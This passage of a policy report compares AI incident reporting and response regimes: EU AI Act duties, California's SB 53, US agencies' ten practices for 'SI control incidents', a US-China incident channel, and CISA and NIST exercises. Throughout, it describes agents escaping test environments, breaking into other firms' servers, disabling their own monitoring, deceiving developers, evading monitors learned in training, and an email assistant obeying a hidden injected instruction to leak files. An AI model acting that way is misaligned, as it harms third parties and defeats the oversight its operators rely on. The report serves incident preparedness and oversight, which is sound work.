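| Chain of events | Initial report | The task, the steps the agent took and the weakness it exploited |
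| Model involved | Initial report | The model's name and version |
| Material that documents the model's involvement | Initial report | A description of the agent's activity logs |
| The provider's response | Initial report | Shutting down the agent and telling the victim |
| Action the provider recommends to the authorities | Initial report | A warning to developers that run agents in a similar way |
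| Root cause analysis, with the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed | Final report at the latest | The instructions that led the agent to the servers, and the reason monitoring missed it |
| Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Final report at the latest | Earlier attempts by agents to leave their assigned network |

Developers provide this information to the best of their knowledge and note what they do not yet have. They may redact details where other EU laws require it. The amount of detail depends on the severity of the incident.

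Unlike CISA's checklist, the template has no field for an attacker's network addresses or tools, which security teams use to search their own systems. It mainly covers what the model did and whom it harmed. This information suits an investigation, but the AI Office would probably have to request more before it could issue a useful technical warning.

The field for recommended action is unusual because the company that had the incident uses it to advise its own regulator on how to respond. It is also the natural place for a developer to ask the AI Office to alert others. Near misses appear only in the last field, as background to an incident that did cause harm, so a company that had only near misses would have no reason to file the form. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final,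 although the Code requires all three.

Signatories of the Code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same view, according to act legal, which is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice. It also compares the arrangement to EU data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty.

This is much weaker than the protection from enforcement that American companies have under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Even if a European report is not a confession, it can describe facts that lead the AI Office to open an investigation. Article 55 protects confidentiality, including for trade secrets, but a company that fears a fine may worry less about publicity than about what the AI Office itself will do.

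### Reports on high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as the safety components of some regulated products. This duty, set out in *Article 73*, uses the same definition of a serious incident, but reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Market surveillance authorities are national regulators that check whether products meet EU rules.

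The company must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms consumers or other groups of people in several countries. The company may start with an incomplete report. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and notify the Commission immediately. Article 55 sets no such deadline for the AI Office.

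Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Council of the EU (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, few if any systems seem likely to trigger a report under Article 73. Even after those dates, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

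National arrangements were also incomplete. In the summer of 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a few countries had told the Commission who their main contact for the Act was. The Commission had released draft guidance on Article 73 for comment in September 2025 but had not yet published a final version. The draft expressly excludes reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), so even the final version may not help developers of general-purpose models.

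Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. They cited Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without the sellers agreeing to raise them. No single algorithm malfunctioned, so each company could conclude that it had nothing to report. The template for general-purpose models has a similar weakness because it asks for "the model involved". A developer can describe other companies' models in the chain of events but may lack access to their records.

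The Omnibus also gave the AI Office some of the work of national authorities. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission, reports under Article 73 go to the Office in these cases. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells a recruitment tool based on its own advanced model might have to report a single incident to the Office under both articles.

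### Whistleblowers and complaints

Two further EU channels accept information about AI companies, but they exist to expose breaches of the law. The AI Act Whistleblower Tool lets people with a professional connection to a company that provides or uses AI, such as employees, anonymously report violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for a dedicated channel of this kind in July 2025 because they considered the existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited.

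A whistleblower could use the tool to tell the AI Office about an incident that an employer had concealed. They could also report dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused harm, if the company had broken the law in dealing with it.

The other channel, which the Commission opened on 31 July 2026, is for companies that build AI products on someone else's general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), such a company can complain that the model's provider has broken its obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents. The company emails a form giving its name, its contact details and why it qualifies, along with any evidence. The Commission treats complaints confidentially.

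The firm behind the email assistant could therefore complain if it warned the model's developer about the leak and the developer failed to report a serious incident. But a complaint would be a poor way to warn of the leak, because the firm would have to argue that the developer had broken the law. The firm might also hesitate to accuse a supplier it could not easily replace.

### California's critical safety incidents

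California enacted its law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *SB 53* put the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in charge of receiving reports, an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the statute as enacted limits to the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
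- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

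Only the provision on deception applies before anyone has suffered harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so developers need not report the expected results of their own safety research. The exclusion would not apply if a model disabled its monitoring software while doing ordinary programming work for its developer. It might not apply if the model did so during a test of its hacking skills either, since that test had a different purpose. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the statute provides no measure for that.

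Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Office might therefore hear about an emergency later than the local police do. Summaries of the law tend to be unclear about who receives these urgent reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, gives both deadlines as if all reports went to the Office.

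California law requires a report to include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can complete this quickly, but the report provides less information than the EU template would. The law does not require a root cause analysis or a final report. A developer that discovers more may amend its report, but does not have to.

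Members of the public can also file reports (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. It can therefore ignore minor complaints, but it also has no duty to review a report from a researcher who has found evidence of a dangerous loss of control.

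The public cannot obtain incident reports under California's public records law. The Office and the state's Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

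From 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers involved. To keep them anonymous, the Office may have to leave out the technical details that would be most useful to others.

The Office receives some information before anything has gone wrong. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes. These summaries could give the Office some context when an incident report arrives.

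### How the two duties compare

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death from tampering with weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model, even without harm |
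| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories of the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; another appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| Confidentiality | Protected under the AI Act, including trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests; the state may share reports with other parts of government |
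| Action after the report | Under the Code, the developer sends updates and a final report; the AI Office may investigate | The Office reviews the report, may pass it on and includes it in an anonymous annual summary |

The EU duty covers many more everyday harms than California's. If a chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, a signatory of the Code would have ten days to report the death. In California, a single death would not count as a catastrophe, and the developer could argue that it had never lost control of the model.

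The laws also differ on stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and did nothing visible with it, the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches would probably call for a report within five days. California would not require a report, because nobody had been injured. But reporting a theft is most useful early, while the developer and the authorities can still try to limit the use of the stolen copy.

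California is stricter than the EU about deception. If a model disabled its own monitoring but caused no damage, the developer might have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services but not to the EU AI Office. A company that operates in both places therefore needs to assess the same event separately under each set of rules, and cannot assume that a report to one government satisfies the other.

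The EU and California can both punish a failure to report. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the European penalty could be far greater for the largest companies. In either place, the authorities must first discover the incident.

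From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In China, besides the 2023 rule on illegal content, a cybersecurity regulation in force since November 2025 requires network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, whether or not AI was involved.

### What the recipients do not have to do

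Neither the EU nor California requires the office that receives a report to help the company that sent it. The AI Office does not have to analyse the model's behaviour, suggest a fix or reply by a set deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the statute does not describe what a review involves.

Neither office has to warn other developers. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment through a flaw in software that several AI companies use, and its developer reports the escape. The other companies need to know within hours. The AI Office could send them a warning that left out confidential details, and the developer could recommend this in its report, but Article 55 does not require the Office to follow the recommendation. California's law lists only government bodies as permitted recipients. The other developers might first hear of the problem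 through the annual summary, long after their own agents had found the same flaw.

Containment falls to the developer, which is usually the only party able to switch off the model or restrict access to it. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but these powers to enforce the Act do not oblige it to respond in an emergency. The procedures around the AI Office can be slow. When national authorities ask the Office to act against an AI system that it alone supervises, the Council of the EU allows it up to four months to say whether it will.

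Either office could do more than the law requires. California's Office of Emergency Services houses the state's cybersecurity centre, which already exchanges warnings about computer attacks. The AI Office employs technical specialists, but in July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team that implements the Act to 200. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide adequate staff and money for enforcement, but sets no number and does not mention an incident response team.

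## What AI safety institutes are asked to do when something goes wrong

Neither the EU AI Office nor California's Office of Emergency Services has to find out why a model misbehaved. AI safety institutes employ people who study such questions, and some institutes see models before the public does. But governments set the institutes up to test models, and most of their work on incidents is advising others. The American institute has gone furthest, inviting developers in October 2026 to send it reports.

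### Institutes built for testing

The UK created its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. It evaluates advanced models, researches their risks and exchanges information with developers and other governments. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles cyberattacks. It takes reports from organisations and helps victims of the most serious attacks.

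A British company whose email assistant leaked customer files would therefore call the NCSC. UK AISI might understand better than anyone else in government why the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction, but its founding role does not oblige it to respond. If an agent escaped its developer's control and damaged another firm's network, the response would need both the NCSC's knowledge of networks and UK AISI's knowledge of models.

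The international network of institutes, launched in November 2024, has even less to do with emergency work. Its founding members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less technical capacity take part. Common testing methods would make it easier for two institutes to compare findings after an incident, but would not give one country a way to warn another overnight.

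In May 2026 the US institute, then still called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI described itself as the industry's primary contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI, but did not list incident response. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

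CAISI's announcement says that the agreements support information-sharing. It does not mention incidents, though the agreements themselves may. Judging by the public description alone, a developer could give CAISI a model, later learn that the model had attacked somebody, and have no obligation to tell CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) likewise describes only arrangements for testing and research.

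Under the AI Action Plan, the institute is supposed to help prepare response teams run by others. According to the passage that Raunak and Cihon quote, this includes helping with the teams' "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site.

To do this, NIST is now considering a two-part update of its main guide to computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans a standing group in which organisations compare their experience of incidents, and may revise its advice on what to log. These steps would help a company handle its own emergency.

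### Japan's guide for other organisations

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) takes a similar approach in its guide, which starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Organisations therefore need ways to detect trouble and limit the damage as well as prevent it. Existing frameworks such as NIST's already cover detection, but Japan AISI considers them inadequate for AI because people cannot always see why a system made a decision and may be unable to control it once it behaves abnormally.

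These features can make the response itself disruptive. Suppose the company with the email assistant cannot tell which other messages the assistant obeyed. It does not know how many customers to warn, and the safest course is to switch off the assistant for everyone. Japan AISI calls this danger excessive system-wide suspension. It proposes two criteria for judging a system before an incident, observability and controllability. If the company had kept a record of what the assistant read and did, and could withdraw its access to files alone, it could contain the leak and keep answering email.

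Japan AISI's guide is intended for policymakers and for executives and security teams at organisations that run AI systems. The institute says the guide is not a list of best practices. An organisation can use it to decide what its response team will need, but would have to look elsewhere for instructions on whom to call.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company is training or evaluating AI agents. CAISSI, as the US institute is now called, developed them with CISA and the Super Intelligence Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA). The document's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains, and not because the agents are cleverer than people.

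The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are measures, explicit or implicit, that define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission could cause a control incident without hacking anything. A control near miss is an event in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

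The agencies group the practices into five phases.

| Phase | Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access that their task requires; use single-use infrastructure; send network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations; build ways to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Score the severity of incidents, run drills, open a channel for reports from outside and bring in independent auditors; start a training run or test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk |
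| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do; watch the model, the software that operates it, the host computer and the network; plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and logs; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve model weights, test environments and tamper-resistant logs, including actions that the safeguards rejected; check whether similar agents were involved |
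| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones; cancel any credentials they obtained; close hidden routes back in |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from a version known to be sound; repair or report the weakness; check that the new controls would have caught the incident; record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target; share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
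| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily inform CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

If the agent in the earlier example broke into another firm's servers during a test to finish its task, the developer would stop it, pause others like it and save the logs. The developer would also cancel the passwords the agent had taken and tell the firm. Before restarting, the developer could replay the agent's actions against the strengthened controls to see whether they would now stop the agent.

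Most of these steps would be familiar to any security team, and the agencies based them on NIST's existing guidance, but some are specific to AI. The agencies tell developers to design controls assuming that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. A monitor may itself be an AI model that reads the agent's output, so developers should treat that output as a possible attack on the monitor. For the same reason, people should verify the key facts of an incident, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the model under investigation.

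Unlike ordinary software, a model may learn from an incident that occurs during training, which complicates recovery. If the developer penalises the agent each time a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor and continue misbehaving. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. The principle is sound, but developers would still have to work out how to apply it to a given model.

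The agencies also advise developers to test their controls by having both people and AI systems attack them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes their caution that developers should use AI for these attacks only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems".

### Whom to notify, and when

Under Practice 9, the developer first meets its legal duties, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA or the police. It then voluntarily reports the agent's behaviour and any near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. The agencies want these reports to explain what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would not help other developers prevent a repeat. National Law Review's detailed account of the reporting phase gives no deadline for reporting to either body.

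Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, a year after CISA's deadline for completing it, and was still under review in November. A Senate bill would also set a 72-hour reporting deadline for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. In the meantime, an American developer's firmest duties to report an AI agent's misbehaviour come from California and the European Union.

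Legal protection is uncertain too. The 2015 information-sharing law would probably protect a description of the flaw that the agent exploited, but it is less likely to protect an account of why the agent exploited it, which is the part CAISSI most wants. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a separate federal programme can shield voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure, but under the new practices the explanation goes to other agencies. National Law Review adds that the practices do not address legal privilege, and suggests that companies have lawyers direct their incident investigations where appropriate. That might protect a company in court, but it could also delay its report.

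### What the practices leave out

The word "uninstructed" excludes any agent action that originated with the operator or an adversarial source. The definition therefore does not cover the email assistant that obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction, a model that somebody secretly trained to misbehave on cue, or a chatbot that writes malicious software at a criminal's request. A developer may not know for days whether an agent acted on its own or followed text it found on a web page, so it would be sensible to follow the same steps until the cause is clear.

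The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices can also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring tool that rejects women would not normally qualify, because neither has got past a control that the operator set.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticized the narrow audience. According to the article, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four AI developers had disclosed since July affected an outside party, and none of the victims had been training or evaluating an agent at the time. The criticism is partly unfair, because practice 8 tells developers to notify victims and share transcripts with them. But a victim still has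 to find and contain the intrusion if the developer notices late or says nothing.

The same article points out that the monitoring layers in the practices omit identity systems, which record the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. Those records often belong to the victim or its suppliers. They are valuable evidence because the agent did not write them and may be unable to alter them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point applies to any company that lets an outside agent into its systems.

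### From CISA's playbook to the new practices

CISA left AI safety out of its January 2025 playbook. In October 2026, it helped write instructions for dealing with AI agents that cause problems when no attacker is involved.

| | CISA's playbook, 2025 | The ten practices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central event | An attack that endangers an AI system or its information | An agent's uninstructed action that compromises its operator's controls |
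| Email assistant that obeys a hidden instruction | Covered | Excluded, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| Agent that breaks into another firm to finish a task | Mostly outside the definition, unless the target is itself an AI system | Covered during training and evaluation |
| Near misses | Covered if the danger was imminent | Covered if an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable |
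| Recipient | CISA | CISA or the police where the law requires it; then CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
| Duty to report | None | None beyond existing law |

The new definition helps with a case the playbook left unclear, in which an agent deletes a database it had permission to control. An operator could now argue that the deletion broke an implicit limit on the task, regardless of the agent's formal permissions.

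The playbook is more complete than the ten practices in another respect, because it lists what CISA might do with a report. The practices set out what developers should do, and the published accounts describe no corresponding steps for CAISI or the NSA. A developer that follows all ten will have contained its own agent and informed the government, but will have no assurance that the government will warn the developer's competitors.

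The guidance is voluntary but may come to carry legal weight. Lawyers who advise AI companies, writing in National Law Review, expect courts to use the practices as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If they are right, a developer that skipped the voluntary report to CAISSI might have to justify that decision in court. No court had to apply the practices in the first weeks after publication.

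### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An agent that escapes from an American test could enter a Chinese network, and the Chinese government might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such incidents.

President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister supported an emergency channel in 2023, when American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended the follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration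 then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic with exceptional hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. Beijing published a matching text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

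Neither term was defined. According to Arab48, the White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel or explain how it would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House also did not say when the channel would start, which events would justify a call or what information each side would provide.

Specialists have suggested which incidents might prompt use of the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would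 exclude most of the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026, while Triolo's might lead to frequent use of the channel. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

In mid-November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said its purpose was to let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, which is the institutes' speciality. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called the channel "proposed" on 12 November. There was no public sign that either government had sent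 a warning through it.

Triolo thinks that both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn the Chinese government about an escaped agent if the developer has not reported it, and the ten practices leave reporting voluntary. He also said that the channel would last only if each side trusted the other with sensitive details. A useful warning might have to explain how the agent got in, which would also show the other side how to carry out such an attack.

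### Whether a testing institute should handle emergencies

Triolo suggested that the channel's technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions. The same argument applies to domestic incidents, because an institute that has already tested a model may have a working copy and staff who know how it behaves. If an agent deceived its monitors, those staff could try to reproduce the behaviour and find out whether other versions share it while a general cyber agency was still asking the developer for access. Developers also already trust CAISI with unreleased models stripped of their safeguards, and any new body would take years to build that trust. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST says that the ten practices draw on CAISI's experience of testing such models securely.

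There is also a case for having responders ready before a disaster. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended emergency protocols for situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. Responders would then need to understand the model as well as the networks it had reached.

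But CAISSI's access depends on consent. Unlike the EU AI Office, it cannot fine a developer for concealing an incident, and the practices give it no power to demand logs or order a shutdown. Triolo himself named new regulatory bodies as an alternative. The experts complained that the White House task force left out the agency infrastructure operators already deal with. The same complaint would apply if CAISSI took over from CISA, because a hospital under attack by an escaped agent is unlikely to think of calling a standards body.

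Emergency work could also damage the testing. A developer that fears an investigation may hand over fewer unreleased models, and an institute that approved of a model's safeguards would be judging its own work if they later failed. The incident may also begin at the institute, because evaluators run capable agents with reduced safeguards, which is the activity that the ten practices cover. If an agent escaped from one of CAISSI's own tests, CAISSI would be responsible for both writing and receiving the report.

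The agencies could avoid these conflicts by dividing the work. CISA could deal with victims and compromised networks while CAISSI studied the model. Practice 9 already supports this division by sending the two kinds of information to different places. The agencies would still need to agree on who takes the first call at night and how quickly CAISSI would share its findings with CISA. The NSA's role also needs settling, since a developer with customers in Europe might hesitate to send its logs to an intelligence agency.

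## What exercises and workshops have shown

In 2024, while it was writing its playbook, CISA organised two exercises in which agencies and companies rehearsed who would take the first call after an AI incident. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss where existing incident response methods fail when AI is involved.

### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts took part, including staff from the FBI, the NSA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department, and from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and IBM. Smaller AI security vendors, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, also participated. Foreign government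 offices did too, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

The invented incident was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA kept the details private, which Axios says is standard for a tabletop exercise. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said only that the exercise explored threats the agency was already seeing and how government and companies could share information about them. He also wanted newer and more experienced AI companies to agree on a common vocabulary, according to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. This modest aim is useful because an engineer may see tampering with a model's training data as a data quality problem, while a security analyst would see it as an intrusion.

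The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an AI security incident in financial services. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted it in San Francisco. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported that CISA planned to use the second exercise to test the draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that already used AI. The participants CISA named in June were all technology companies or government agencies. Banks and other customers are often the first to notice a problem, so the playbook needed to work for them too.

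CISA's figure of about 150 specialists for the playbook covers both exercises. If few people attended both, the September exercise was roughly twice as large as the June one.

CISA has published detailed results from other exercises. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), for example, is a public after-action report on a general cyber exercise. In its announcements about the AI exercises, the agency says that the scenarios helped refine the playbook, but does not say which steps caused trouble, where participants disagreed or how long a warning took to reach everyone.

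One publicly visible change to the text is in the definition of an incident. According to SecurityWeek, the June exercise counted an event as an incident only if it was "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and required intervention. The published playbook has no such threshold. Under the June wording, a company could have argued that the secret copying of a model's weights was not an incident, because the model would keep working normally. CISA's announcements do not explain the change, so it may have come from the exercises or from comments on the draft.

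FS-ISAC (2024), the information-sharing centre for financial firms, invited members in the Americas to rehearse a different kind of incident in a half-day exercise the following month, on 27 October. In the scenario, somebody uses deepfakes to persuade the public that financial firms are unsafe, which could start a run on them. CISA's playbook would not treat this as an AI cybersecurity incident, because nobody attacks an AI system. The response would also need different people, and FS-ISAC opened the exercise to staff who manage liquidity and brand reputation as well as those working on AI. The invitation was written before the exercise, so it gives no results.

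### NIST's workshop of May 2026

NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 was a day of talks and discussion, with no simulated incident. It set aside an hour for group sessions in which practitioners could describe their own experience. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. The report collects the views of people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. It is good evidence of what responders find difficult, but it does not measure how often each difficulty occurs.

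The speakers disagreed somewhat about how much AI changes incident response. Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, argued that responding to AI incidents is not a new discipline. Companies need to apply the same planning to new assets, such as models and training data, according to his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also wanted to keep the existing sequence of steps, but thought AI agents had opened a serious gap in each one. NIST's report is closer to Lambros's view, warning that response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, as quoted by MeriTalk.

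Zenity and Amazon both sell services in this field, so they benefit if companies worry about it. But the problems they described follow from how agents work, and NIST's report describes them too.

### Finding out what an agent did

Security teams normally monitor network traffic, individual computers and user accounts. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the NIST report, this monitoring may miss hidden instructions, changes in a model's behaviour and actions that an agent had no permission to take. For example, the email assistant from earlier sections used its own valid account to send an ordinary message with files attached, so the network traffic might not have looked unusual. The evidence of the attack is in the text the assistant read and the steps it took afterwards.

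Participants therefore recommended recording more of what happens inside the AI system, including its reasoning. There may be little to examine at present. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, told the workshop that AI infrastructure is often unlogged and that parts of it exist only briefly. Saul added that a model's behaviour can drift without setting off a conventional alarm.

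Better records would create a privacy problem, because a full log of the email assistant's work would contain every message it had read, including customers' personal details. MeriTalk reported that participants recognised this conflict. A company could limit the risk by encrypting the logs and deleting them after a few months, but the evidence would be gone if it discovered an incident later.

Even with good logs, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. Lambros said that an investigation can fail unless the company had already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce the event. For the email assistant, these would include the exact version of the model, its settings, the message and any other documents it had consulted.

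The variation also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the assistant obeys a hidden instruction in one attempt out of 20. If the developer changes something, ten attempts without a failure would be weak evidence that the change worked, because an unrepaired assistant would pass the same test about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The developer would need 59 attempts in a row without a failure to bring that figure below 5 per cent. A customer with no access to the original version of the model could not run a fair test.

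### Stopping an agent that holds many credentials

When malicious software infects a laptop, responders can disconnect it from the network. This is often not enough for an AI agent, which may hold passwords or access tokens for email, file storage, a customer database and a payment service. The tokens still work after the company disconnects one computer, so the damage can continue if an attacker has copied them or if the agent also runs elsewhere.

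Workshop participants proposed containing an agent according to what it has permission to do. Responders would cancel its credentials one by one, starting with the most dangerous. They can do this only if the company already has a list of the agent's accounts and permissions, and participants asked for better management of such accounts. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures can unfold faster than people react, so responders may not have enough time even with a complete list.

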